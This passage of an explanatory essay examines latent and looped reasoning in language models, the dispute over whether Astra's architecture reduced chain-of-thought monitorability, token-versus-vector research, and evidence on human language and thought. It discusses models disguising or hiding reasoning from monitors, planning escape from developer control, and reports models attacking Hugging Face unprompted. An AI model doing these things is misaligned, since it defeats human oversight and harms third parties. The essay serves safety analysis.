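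If the figure is right, it rules out anything like a long chain of continuous thoughts, which would make a model hundreds or thousands of times deeper. But it doesn't settle whether Astra uses loops. Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied that it does, and OpenAI could have doubled the depth with ordinary layers. Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses loops, partly because the technique had already worked well in published research. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers described the looping as limited, while Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that the company disputes The Information's account.

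The figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and GPT-4 wasn't Astra's immediate predecessor. Redwood thinks the models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times deeper than those models. Hashim thinks the figure suggests that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 couldn't do much in one step. Astra must write down long chains of dependent steps, but better training could still let it do far more than GPT-4 in a pass of the same depth.

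### Did looping make Astra harder to read?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra, acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The timing made looping an obvious possible cause.

Raschka argues that nobody has shown looping to be the cause. A loop adds computation in hidden states before the next token, as extra layers do, and the model can still write out its reasoning. Looping may let the model solve a problem with fewer written steps, but so does making the model larger. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and Raschka doubts that Sol's lower token use strongly concerns anyone. Raschka compares a more capable model to a well-prepared student in a maths exam, who needs less scrap paper and crosses out less.

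Astra's record fits this explanation reasonably well. At equal accuracy it writes fewer tokens than Sol, though not always fewer overall. Raschka also notes that OpenAI associates the loss of monitorability mostly with shorter, less informative chains of thought, which could have several causes. OpenAI had also changed other things, including the pretraining data mix and the grading used in reinforcement learning.

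But the argument shows only that looping is no worse than other ways of adding the same depth. If more depth lets a model leave out steps that a reader would want to see, both looping and adding layers have that drawback, and looping makes the depth easier to add. Redwood says the cause of Astra's decline is unclear, but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. One could test this by training two models that differ only in whether they loop and giving both the same reinforcement learning. Only a company with OpenAI's resources could do this for a model like Astra.

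Pachocki had said in the original reply that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki (2026) gave those reasons in *An Alien Mind*, five days after The Information's report. OpenAI's method depends on rewarding a model for its results without supervising its chain of thought, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. That separation is breaking down because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Better pretraining has also made them much smarter even without a written chain of thought.

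The essay doesn't mention looping. Pachocki knows much more about Astra than outside critics do, but also has an interest in defending the company's design. The point about pretraining is plausible either way, and it weakens the earlier reassurance about GPT-4. If a model can become much smarter without writing anything, a model with depth similar to GPT-4's may not need to write as much as GPT-4 would have.

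### Is the saving worth it?

The main argument for looping is lower cost. Kahn notes that many businesses complain about the price of the most advanced models. A looped model can match a larger one while using less memory, and *SMELT* found a saving even when memory was held equal. Kahn also writes that looping reduces the computing power needed for each prompt. That can be true if the looped model writes fewer tokens or replaces a model that needs more computing power, but each additional loop increases the computing power needed for every token.

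The looped design in *SMELT* saves a modest amount of compute. It reaches the same result with 6.8% to 18.0% less, which is equivalent to having about 7% to 22% more compute for an ordinary model. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Redwood uses, that is two to six weeks' growth. The design also makes a model about one and a half times as deep, an increase that would otherwise take about two years at Redwood's rate. On these numbers, a company that gave up looping would lose little and would keep its models' unwritten chains of reasoning substantially shorter.

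There are three reasons to be careful with this comparison. The looped models improved faster with compute than the ordinary ones, so the saving might be larger in a frontier model. They also did better on practical tests than you would expect from their text prediction alone. And *SMELT* didn't test how looping affects long reasoning after reinforcement learning, the setting in which frontier companies would use it.

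Readable reasoning has already proved useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that chains of thought were one of the few ways to reconstruct what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless".

Redwood argues more generally that some of the most dangerous things a model could do, such as planning to escape its developer's control, probably take a long series of steps that depend on earlier ones. A shallow model has to put some of that planning into text, where people may notice it. Redwood doesn't expect tools for reading hidden states to replace this safeguard soon, and thinks they may work less well on deep models, which could follow several lines of thought at once or rely more on non-human concepts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues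 suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason. They want models that can reason for a very long time but have to return to readable text at short intervals.

However, a readable chain of thought is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model can do harmful reasoning in its hidden states while its text looks innocent, and that some harmful actions need little reasoning at all. They also expect that more advanced models may learn to disguise what they write. If monitoring the text will become unreliable anyway, a company loses less by weakening it. Pachocki's essay proposes combining the text with monitors that directly access a model's internal states. But those monitors are still a research project, and until they work well, the text is harder to replace.

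Korbak and colleagues ask companies to measure how well people can monitor each model, to weigh the result when deciding whether to train or release it, and to explain in the model's published documentation any decision to use a design that makes its reasoning unreadable. They don't ask companies to rule out new designs. They would even accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in a model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what people want, but they don't discuss giving up monitorability for lower costs.

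Pachocki, Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Shlegeris all co-wrote the paper, so the two sides of the Astra dispute had agreed on these recommendations a year earlier. OpenAI published its findings on Astra's monitorability, but it hadn't published the number of layers, the number of loops, if any, or a comparison with a version without loops. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised more details of the design. The numbers of layers and loops would be enough for a rough estimate of how far Astra can reason between tokens, and Redwood has proposed that companies routinely disclose this kind of information.

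## Does turning thoughts into discrete symbols also help?

Written tokens help people monitor a model, and they may also help the model itself. Picking a token discards useful detail from the hidden state, but it can also discard small mistakes.

### Rounding removes small errors

Suppose a model has to double the number 3 four times, and each step adds an error of 0.2. It can carry the inexact value forward or round it to the nearest whole number after every step.

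| Step | Correct value | Carried forward | Rounded every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.2 | 6.2 → 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 12.6 | 12.2 → 12 |
| 3 | 24 | 25.4 | 24.2 → 24 |
| 4 | 48 | 51.0 | 48.2 → 48 |

Without rounding, each doubling also doubles the earlier errors, and the final answer is off by 3. Rounding after each step removes the error before the next doubling, but only if the error is less than half the distance between neighbouring values. An error of 0.6 in the first step would turn the 6 into a 7, and later rounding couldn't fix it.

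Picking the most likely token has a similar effect. If a hidden state is slightly off but "48" still gets the highest score, the next pass starts from exactly the same table entry as if the state had been perfect. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, call this "discretization-reset". A continuous thought has no such reset, so its errors enter the next step. If each step adds random noise of size σ to each of the d numbers in a vector, they calculate an average squared error after M steps of

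dσ² × (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. With L = 2, the squared error after ten steps is about 350,000 times the squared error from a single step. With L = 0.5, it is 1.33 times as large and stays there however many steps follow.

A long chain of vectors can therefore be reliable if each step shrinks the errors it receives. Zou and colleagues state the formula as an equality, but they prove only an upper limit, which doesn't show that errors grow in practice. Their plots show Coconut's six continuous thoughts moving closer together and settling into a small region, which looks more like errors shrinking than growing.

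They also tested the idea by adding noise to two GPT-2 models as they solved GSM8K's maths word problems. The text model's accuracy stayed flat until the noise reached a threshold, then fell sharply, while Coconut's began to fall at the smallest amount of noise. This fits the theory, but the comparison is biased towards text. They added the noise to the text model's final hidden state just before it scored the tokens, and no later position can read that state. In Coconut, they added it to the vector that the model fed back. The experiment didn't test errors in the text model's lower layers, which would enter its KV cache.

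Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, ran a similar test on VITAL, a model that mixes tokens with continuous thoughts. At each step, a small extra network estimates whether the model should write something down. If the estimate is at least 50%, the program picks a token, and otherwise it feeds back the hidden state. To create training examples, Zhou and colleagues used a separate tool to rate the importance of each token in a written solution, kept the top fifth, and replaced the stretches in between with vectors. One problem asks how much longer a car must drive at 80 miles per hour to cover 1,000 miles if it has already driven for 6 hours. With v for a vector, the two versions of the solution are:

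```
text     80 * 6 = 480     1000 - 480 = 520     520 / 80 = 6.5
VITAL    v * 6 v          v - 480 v            v 6.5
```

With noise added to the hidden states of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, VITAL lost clearly less accuracy on GSM8K than Coconut did. Without noise, VITAL scored 44.2% with 11.5 steps, Coconut scored 33.2% with 8, and full text scored 49.4% with 28.3.

The choice of tokens mattered too. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, keeping the most important tokens gave an average of 65.4% on four maths tests, compared with 64.1% for random tokens and 62.1% for the least important ones. Coconut scored 62.0%, so writing the least important tokens barely helped. This supports the idea that a few exact numbers can steady a chain of vectors. But the written tokens also gave the model definite training targets, which could explain some of the gain.

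A direct measurement suggests that growing errors are only part of the problem. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) compared the vectors a model predicted while reasoning about images with the correct ones. When the model fed back its own predictions, the cosine similarity fell from 0.484 for the first vector to 0.430 for the seventh. When the researchers supplied the correct values for the first six vectors, the similarity for the seventh was only 0.478. Earlier errors made the seventh prediction worse, but the first prediction was already far from its target.

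### Exploring and executing

A model can tolerate more noise when one option is well ahead of the others. Zou and colleagues prove that if the most likely token has probability p, its score leads the runner-up's by at least log(p / (1 − p)). The same confidence makes the model worse at keeping several options open. With B branches worth exploring, they compare the model's probabilities with an even split, using the expression

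log B + p log p + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (B − 1))

This is the smallest possible KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For four branches, it ranges from 0, when each gets 25%, to 1.39, when one gets 100%.

| Probability of the top branch | Minimum lead in score | Minimum distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.95 |
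| 99% | 4.6 | 1.32 |

According to Zou and colleagues, this trade-off between exploring and executing explains why Coconut did better than reasoning in text on ProsQA's search puzzles and worse on GSM8K's arithmetic. Reasoning in text commits the model to one path, which it follows precisely. Coconut's uncertainty about which path to take helps it search but leaves it vulnerable to noise.

The mathematics is sound for a single step, but the explanation of Coconut's results is doubtful. Almost all of Coconut's gain on ProsQA came from its training stages, and deleting its continuous thoughts hardly changed its answers. Zou and colleagues' plots of the model's uncertainty also show only one problem from each test. Vectors can work well for arithmetic too, since the small looped transformers that Xu and Sato trained evaluated arithmetic expressions almost perfectly.

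A model also doesn't have to make the same compromise at every step. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoTS*, let the program pick a token as usual, then mix its vector with a blend of the most likely candidates. If the two leading candidates have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the blend's share of the next input is

α = p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

The share is 1% when the probabilities are 99% and 1%, and 45% when they are 55% and 45%. It never exceeds half, so the chosen token always has at least as much weight as the blend.

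With Qwen3.5-9B, this method averaged 81.5% on six tests of mathematics and science, compared with 76.3% for ordinary text and 78.0% for Soft Thinking, which feeds back only the blend. When Yu and colleagues changed the formula so that the blend could replace the token entirely, the average fell to 78.5%. The best version gave the blend only about 4% of the weight on average, so it was very close to reasoning in text. These differences are somewhat uncertain, because three of the six tests were AIME exams with 30 problems each, and one problem changes the average by more than half a point.

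### One path at a time, many attempts

A model that reasons in text can explore by backtracking, or by running several times and sampling different tokens. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that sampling several chains adds exploration not covered by their theorem, which is about a single chain.

Choosing tokens at random can help even when a model gets only one attempt. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-4-12B averaged 81.9% with random sampling but only 58.1% when the program always took the most likely token. The gap probably overstates the value of exploring. Without sampling, the model scored 18.7% on GPQA, a four-option science test where guessing would get 25%, so many of its attempts presumably never reached a usable answer.

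Varied attempts are essential for reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the rewards:

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose one of four attempts is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Then A is 1.73 for the correct attempt and −0.58 for each of the others. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four attempts were identical, they would get the same reward, and the model would have nothing to learn from.

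Tokens provide this variety, which a deterministic chain of continuous thoughts lacks. But developers can add randomness in other ways, as they have with blended tokens. In VITAL, training adjusts the probability of writing a token or continuing with a vector, and the probability of each token, but assigns no probability to the vectors' contents. Even so, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's average score on four mathematics and science tests from 41.6% to 50.8%.

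### Known inputs make training fast

The tokens of a training text are known in advance, so a developer can train a model on all 1,000 positions of a 1,000-token text in one forward pass. If each position instead takes the hidden state from the previous position as input, an exact calculation requires 1,000 passes, one after another.

The Full-bandwidth Transformer showed that a few parallel runs over the whole text can approximate this. *Attention Latent Feedback* explains that the k-th run is exact for the first k tokens and approximate for the rest. Two runs were enough for its models, and a third brought negligible improvement.

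*The Temporal Residual* (2026), which adds feedback to already trained models, uses six runs and calculates weight updates from only the last two. Models trained with fewer runs did well when tested with that same number, but got worse as further runs approached the exact result, which is what a model computes when it writes text. Feedback therefore requires a few extra runs in current designs, though the right number varies between them.

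Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) avoid most of these extra runs in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. They first give the text to a second model, the teacher, which can process all positions at once. At each position, they take the teacher's probabilities for its 1,024 most likely next tokens and turn them into a blended vector. The new model, LIFT, receives this vector together with the ordinary token and learns to predict both the next token and the teacher's next set of probabilities. In the last tenth of training, LIFT uses its own predictions instead of the teacher's, as it must when it runs without a teacher.

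On a shell game with five objects, an ordinary two-layer transformer failed at 12 rearrangements, even after eight times as much training. LIFT learned from that transformer but solved all the games with 12 rearrangements. With a teacher that had learned step by step, LIFT reached 96% on 32 rearrangements and 65% on 64, after training on no more than 16. In language models of up to 1 billion parameters, LIFT matched or beat ordinary transformers that used the same amount of computing.

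Fast training therefore requires inputs that are available in advance. Text provides them without extra work, but they don't have to be symbols. This advantage also matters less in reinforcement learning, because a model has to generate its attempts one step at a time whether it uses tokens or vectors.

### A written record to learn from

Developers train language models on trillions of words, including proofs, worked solutions and arguments that people wrote for each other. A new model can learn to reason step by step from this text before reinforcement learning begins, but no comparable collection of useful hidden states exists.

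Even if developers saved an existing model's hidden states, another model couldn't easily learn from them. Tirosh and colleagues point out that hidden states have no shared coordinates, so the 17th number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the 17th in another's. They chose token probabilities partly for this reason, since each probability refers to the same token in any two models with the same token list. In their early experiments, another model's hidden states were also harder for LIFT to predict.

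Human language offers a large body of examples and a common format. A developer who already has a strong model can rely less on the human examples by using that model to produce new training material. The common format is harder to replace, although a group of related models could develop their own.

### Symbols that aren't words

Most of these experiments use words, digits and arithmetic signs, which could help because they are discrete or because they are familiar. Testing invented symbols, which are discrete but unfamiliar, separates the two explanations.

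Ramji and colleagues taught language models letter codes with a vocabulary of only 64 symbols and at most 128 symbols per problem. Choosing one of 64 symbols takes 6 bits, so a full sequence contains at most 768 bits, just over 1% of the capacity of a single hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning, with the model's built-in long reasoning mode switched off. The token counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

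| Test | English, accuracy | English, tokens | Symbols, accuracy | Symbols, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 |
| GPQA | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 |

Unlike Coconut's vectors, these symbols clearly influenced the answers. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the symbols, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 82.8%, about the same as the original model's 82.4%. With blank tokens instead, accuracy was 78.6%. So a model can benefit from writing symbols that no person can read.

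The AIME result is less impressive than it looks. The model could write at most 128 invented symbols, so at least 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens were ordinary text. On the hardest problems, it apparently did most of its reasoning in words after the symbols ended.

The model also needed English to learn the code. When Ramji and colleagues skipped the stage that used written solutions and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model scored 82.0% on MATH-500, no better than before training. Its symbols were as discrete as those in the successful version, but it had no examples of how to use them.

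In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived their symbols more directly from written reasoning. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, turns each solution into an image of its text and compresses the image into a short series of vectors. It then replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 learned vectors, each with its own symbol. A language model learns to write these symbols before its answer, first by imitation and then through reinforcement learning.

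In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, this reduced the reasoning for a GSM8K problem from 127 tokens to 6.5 symbols, but accuracy fell from 81.2% to 63.3%. Coconut scored 16.1% with the same model. On MATH-500, the method scored higher than text reasoning in a model with 2 billion parameters (34.0% against 29.2%) but lower in one with 8 billion (54.0% against 69.4%). Expanding the vocabulary from 2,500 symbols to 10,000 improved accuracy, but expanding it to 40,000 brought no further gain, so vocabulary size was apparently not the main obstacle by then.

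A separate decoder can translate the symbols back into rough English. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoder's translation had the correct arithmetic (3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540) but gave the distances in miles instead of metres.

Chang and colleagues credit the discrete symbols with preventing the drift that affects continuous thoughts. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, found evidence against this. They altered the symbols in the version trained only by imitation, which had an accuracy of 53% with its original symbols. Using symbols from a different problem made no difference, random replacements gave 52%, and deleting the symbols gave 51%. When they hid the question from the part of the process that produces the answer, accuracy dropped to 1%. The symbols contained recoverable reasoning, but the model answered from the question and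 made little use of them. The test didn't cover the final version, where reinforcement learning may have changed this.

Wei and colleagues then trained continuous vectors so that a decoder could recover the written solution from them and a second model could answer from them without seeing the question. With 32 vectors per problem, a Qwen model of the same size scored 63.8% on GSM8K, slightly better than Chang and colleagues' final result, though with about five times as many steps. At least on this test, the reasoning didn't need to be discrete once the training forced the vectors to contain a solution and the answer to depend on it.

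### What only discreteness provides

Better training methods can weaken most of the advantages in this section except error correction, which requires a limited set of states with gaps between them. If every possible vector means something slightly different, no process can tell a small error from a small difference in meaning.

A network could learn to make these corrections internally by pulling nearby hidden states towards the same point. It would then have its own symbols, even if it never wrote them down. If the whole vector could settle at only 100,000 points, it would carry the same 16.6 bits as a token.

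But a model can also correct each number in a vector separately. Suppose it feeds back 1,000 numbers and rounds each to 0 or 1. A value of 0.9 becomes 1 and a value of 0.2 becomes 0, so small errors disappear, yet the vector still carries up to 1,000 bits. Ordinary computers work this way, processing many bits at once and restoring each to 0 or 1. A reasoning model could in principle have reliable steps and far more bandwidth than text provides, without using human words.

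## Do humans think in words?

Both sides of the debate over whether reasoning in text limits machines appeal to human thought. Making a machine reason in words looks like a handicap if people do their best thinking without them. But if words are what made human thinking more capable than that of other animals, a machine that stops using them could lose more than it gains.

### Three views of language and thought

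In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner code rather than in a spoken language such as English or Mandarin. Like the formal languages of logic, this code has symbols for things and relations, and rules for combining them. One argument for such a code is that anyone who can think that Susan loves John can also think that John loves Susan. This is easy to explain if both thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different order. On this view, thoughts are discrete, like the letter codes that Ramji and colleagues taught their models, but they don't consist of words.

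The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued in the 1930s that the language people speak shapes how they think, an idea called linguistic relativity. In its strong form, a language limits what its speakers can think, which is the concept argument applied to people. In its weak form, words and grammar only make some thoughts quicker or easier. *Neurolinguistic Relativity* describes one way this could happen, proposed by the psychologist Gary Lupyan. When someone learns the name of a category, the brain associates it with the category's distinctive features. Activating the name then feeds back into perception, so the person sees members of the category as more alike.

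*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) argues that people use language mainly to convey thoughts, not to form them. Part of the evidence is that most words have several meanings. This ambiguity is useful in conversation, because speakers can reuse short words and let listeners work out the meaning from context. It would be odd in a code for thought, because someone thinking about a bank already knows whether they mean a riverbank or a financial institution.

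The psychologist Steven Pinker makes essentially the bandwidth argument about people, in a passage that Rothschild (2024) quotes in *Language and Thought*. He says that people speak slowly, so they put only a fraction of a thought into words, but "thick cables" carry huge amounts of information between parts of the brain.

### People who have lost language

Damage to the left side of the brain, usually from a stroke, can cause aphasia, the loss of some or all of a person's language. If people needed language to reason, severe aphasia should destroy their reasoning too.

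*Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) tested three men with severe aphasia. The men heard sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and one of the lion killing the man. They got 49, 32 and 38 right out of 100, no better than guessing. But they could still add, subtract, multiply and divide, even when the order of the numbers mattered as word order does in those sentences, as in 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. They also solved expressions with brackets, which are nested like a sentence with a clause inside it.

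The men had lost grammar more than vocabulary, since each could match at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. They had also learned arithmetic long before their injuries, and one had been a university professor with advanced mathematical skills. The study therefore shows that adults can calculate without grammar. But as Science News' *Math minus Grammar* points out, it probably won't settle whether children use language to develop their sense of number.

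Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended the test to logic. In one task, participants saw that 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7 and that 6, 8 became 8, 6, 8, and had to work out what 8, 4, 2 would become. The answer is 2, 4, 8, 4, 2, because the rule is to write the list backwards and then forwards without repeating the first number. In another task, they chose the piece that completed a pattern of shapes. Two people with severe aphasia, who scored at or below chance on tests of sentence comprehension, got 25 and 26 out of 30 on the patterns. Kean and colleagues found their reasoning intact on both tasks.

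One of the two, S.A., seems to be one of the men from 2005, since he has the same initials, the same unusual cause of injury and the right age. S.A. also took part in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, a study of how people understand pictures of events. Some of the most striking evidence therefore comes from the same few people. But one person who reasons normally without grammar is enough to show that reasoning doesn't require grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues cite many other cases, including people who could still plan, find their way around and work out what someone else believed.

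On average, though, people with aphasia do worse at reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia to 23 without. On a task that involved arranging pictures into a story, the group with aphasia scored 35% and the other group 61%. On a task that needs less reasoning, finding what is missing from a drawing, the scores were 49% and 69%. After adjustments for age, education, time since the stroke and size of the injury, only the difference on the story task was statistically significant. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, possibly because people use inner speech to keep track of a problem.

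This is fairly weak evidence that reasoning depends on language. The injuries in the aphasia group were more than four times as large on average, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for damage to neighbouring regions. By the test's norms, fewer people with aphasia were significantly impaired at ordering the pictures (13.5%) than at finding what was missing (18.9%). Language comprehension accounted for only about 7% of the variation in story scores left after the adjustments.

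Baldo and colleagues also tested a woman they call Chelsea, who was born with hearing loss and had no exposure to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but poorly on tests of reasoning. She had no brain injury that could explain the poor results, but someone who grows up without language also misses most of what other people learn from conversation and school. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, deaf children who grow up with little or no language can still learn mathematics and reason about relations and causes, although some of these abilities develop late.

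### What brain scans show

Scans of healthy people can show whether the brain's language areas are active during reasoning. Researchers first locate these areas in each person by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words, then measure activity in the same areas during a reasoning task. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these areas respond strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic, logic or computer code.

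In their experiment on logic, Kean and colleagues compared problems like these:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| No heavy box is green. This box is heavy. Therefore it isn't green. | No heavy box is green. This box is green. Therefore it isn't heavy. |

The two problems use almost the same words, so any extra activity during the harder one should come from the extra reasoning. Activity in the language areas increased little or not at all. Deduction used other regions, while working out the rules for number lists used a network that is active during many kinds of difficult tasks.

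This comparison can't rule out inner speech altogether, because any activity that both problems cause equally cancels out. But if people reasoned in language, harder reasoning should require more language.

Scans also can't show whether a person needs a region that is active. Pictures of events activated the language areas in healthy people, though less than sentences did. But S.A. and another man, both with extensive damage to those areas, understood the pictures as well as healthy people did. The healthy participants may have been putting the pictures into words without needing to.

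### The voice in the head

Many people believe they think in words because they notice themselves doing it. On average, people report inner speech about 20% of the time when researchers ask them at random moments what is going through their minds (Langland-Hassan, Faries et al., 2015, *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*).

Langland-Hassan and colleagues tested inner speech in 11 people with aphasia. Participants saw two pictures, such as a box and some socks, and had to decide without speaking whether the names rhymed. They got 54% right, close to guessing, while healthy volunteers got 91%. When an experimenter said pairs of words aloud, the people with aphasia judged 87% correctly. They could recognise a rhyme but apparently couldn't produce the sounds in their heads. Or they may have been unable to hold both words in mind for long enough.

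The study tested rhyming, not reasoning, so it bears on this question only indirectly. It suggests that inner speech can fail while other abilities largely survive, since seven of the 11 participants had normal attention scores and the other four were only mildly impaired. But *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* notes that inner speech can remain relatively intact when ordinary speech fails. Some patients who reason well may therefore still be using words silently.

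Some people without brain injury report little or no inner speech. In a 2024 experiment by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, such people did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes than people who reported a lot of it. They did just as well at switching between tasks, although earlier research had suggested that people use inner speech for this.

Albert Einstein gave the best-known account of thinking without words in a letter that the mathematician Jacques Hadamard published in his 1945 book on mathematical invention. Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. He said he combined images and something like muscular sensations, and had to search laboriously for words only at a later stage. He may have been mistaken, since people have limited insight into how their minds work. But even if he was right, he still needed words later to turn his ideas into something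 other people could check.

### When words and symbols help

The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, not even for "one". In a 2008 study, Frank, Everett, Fedorenko and Gibson asked Pirahã speakers to lay out as many objects as an experimenter had. They did this perfectly, even with larger numbers, when they could match the objects one by one, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words don't change people's basic understanding of quantity but help them keep track of it.

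Rothschild gives symbols a larger role, citing research on how people learn mathematics to argue that the mind seems to need them to understand exact quantities above three. The Pirahã study doesn't refute this, because a person can pair off two rows of objects without knowing how many there are.

Notation also matters. In ordinary digits, 36 × 47 breaks down into 36 × 40 = 1,440 and 36 × 7 = 252, which add up to 1,692. In Roman numerals, the same problem is XXXVI × XLVII, which is much harder to break down. The three men Varley and colleagues tested had lost most of their grammar, but they could still use a good notation. All their problems were in digits, the format they handled best, and they could write down intermediate steps.

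The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that language lets people combine their knowledge in ways that other animals can't. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* describes a supporting experiment in which adults had to work out which way they were facing by combining the geometry of their surroundings with other cues. They did worse if they also had to repeat sentences, perhaps because this made it harder to use language to combine the cues. Fedorenko and colleagues object that people with severe aphasia can still find their way around, and that some effects of this kind may not involve the brain's language areas.

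Other critics think Fedorenko and colleagues have underestimated what language does outside such tasks. Watumull argues in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times in 2024 that people don't need language to have thoughts, but that language can enhance them. Someone thinking about democracy, for example, might rehearse conversations about it.

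Dove's view fits the evidence well. Most of the tasks that people with aphasia have completed are short, and solving short puzzles without language doesn't show that anyone could develop a political theory without it. Charles Darwin thought that a long train of thought needs words just as a long calculation needs figures or algebra, and the argument for giving a model a chain of thought is similar.

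### From human minds to language models

If thought isn't language, a language model might never match human intelligence, because it has only the part of the mind that handles words. The linguist Kyle Mahowald told The New York Times in 2024 that language models seemed to be starting to mimic the brain's language network while falling short on reasoning. Buckner, writing about models of the GPT-4 era, also compares a language model on its own to the human language faculty, but concludes that it could serve as the inner speech of a larger system that also has modules for memory, perception and planning.

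Brain scans show that the language areas of a human brain do little of the reasoning, but it doesn't follow that a network that learns from text can do only what those areas do. A language model is named for the text it reads and writes, not for how it works inside. Text contains the results of human reasoning, and learning to predict the next line of a proof may require learning some of the reasoning behind it. In MIT's *Separating logic and language*, Kean suggests only that studying the differences between these models and the brain might help people design future models.

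Rothschild treats language models as evidence that language helps thought. Rothschild argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language can reason well across many subjects, while systems that drive cars, recognise faces or play board games remain specialists. The proposed explanation is that language compresses information. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, but a low-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. Most of the extra bits record details such as what the thief looked like. Language leaves out most of what people don't care about, so predicting text involves far fewer possibilities than predicting video.

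Rothschild accepts that the claim could be false. A video model with no language training that reasoned well about causes, numbers and people's behaviour would refute it. So would a game-playing system without language that learned new games as quickly as people do. Rothschild agrees that thought is possible without language, and claims only that language makes some kinds of inference much easier.

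In the bandwidth argument, compression is a loss, while Rothschild thinks it makes general reasoning feasible. These positions are compatible, because a model can benefit from the compression in its training text and then reason in some other form. Coconut and MUX, for example, learned from written solutions but reasoned in vectors. Rothschild's argument therefore supports training models on language more than it supports making them reason in it. It also doesn't fully separate the benefits of language from those of the knowledge people have written down, as Rothschild partly acknowledges.

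A language model does most of its computing without words, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. A model that reasons in text is therefore most like a person who thinks without words but takes notes in words. The notes preserve exact results for later use, much as number words help people remember exact quantities.

The parallel between human thought and model reasoning is weakest in timing. A person can consider a mental image for hours before trying to describe it, but a standard transformer has to write a token after every pass through its layers. The human evidence therefore gives some support to developers who want models to think for longer between tokens.

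This evidence gives much less support to the concept argument. Einstein could record what he learned from his images even though they weren't verbal, which leaves open whether some thoughts can't be expressed in any language. A person's notes can be much simpler than the thinking that produced them and still let that person resume the work.

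## Could there be thoughts that no human language can express?

The concept argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system reasons only in human language.
2. Human language can express only concepts that humans can grasp.
3. Some achievements require other concepts.
4. Therefore the system can't reach those achievements.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

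No current model reasons only in human language, because most of its computation happens in vectors. A language model playing chess might recognise a kind of position that players have never named, and write only its move. It could use the same unnamed concept throughout a long chain of thought, as long as it could recognise the concept from the text on every pass. The model needs words only when it has to carry a thought back to its first layer and can't rebuild it from what it has already written, so the argument that human language limits its thinking has to be about thoughts of that kind.

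### Minds with limits

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Nagel (1974) argues that there are facts people could never represent, however long our species lasts. His example is the bat, which finds its way by sonar. A person could study a bat's brain in every detail without learning what sonar feels like to the bat.

The facts Nagel describes are about experience, and engineers built sonar without knowing them. Reasoning in vectors instead of words wouldn't reveal them either. On Nagel's account, people lack the bat's point of view, and a machine doesn't acquire that point of view by feeding its hidden states back in as input.

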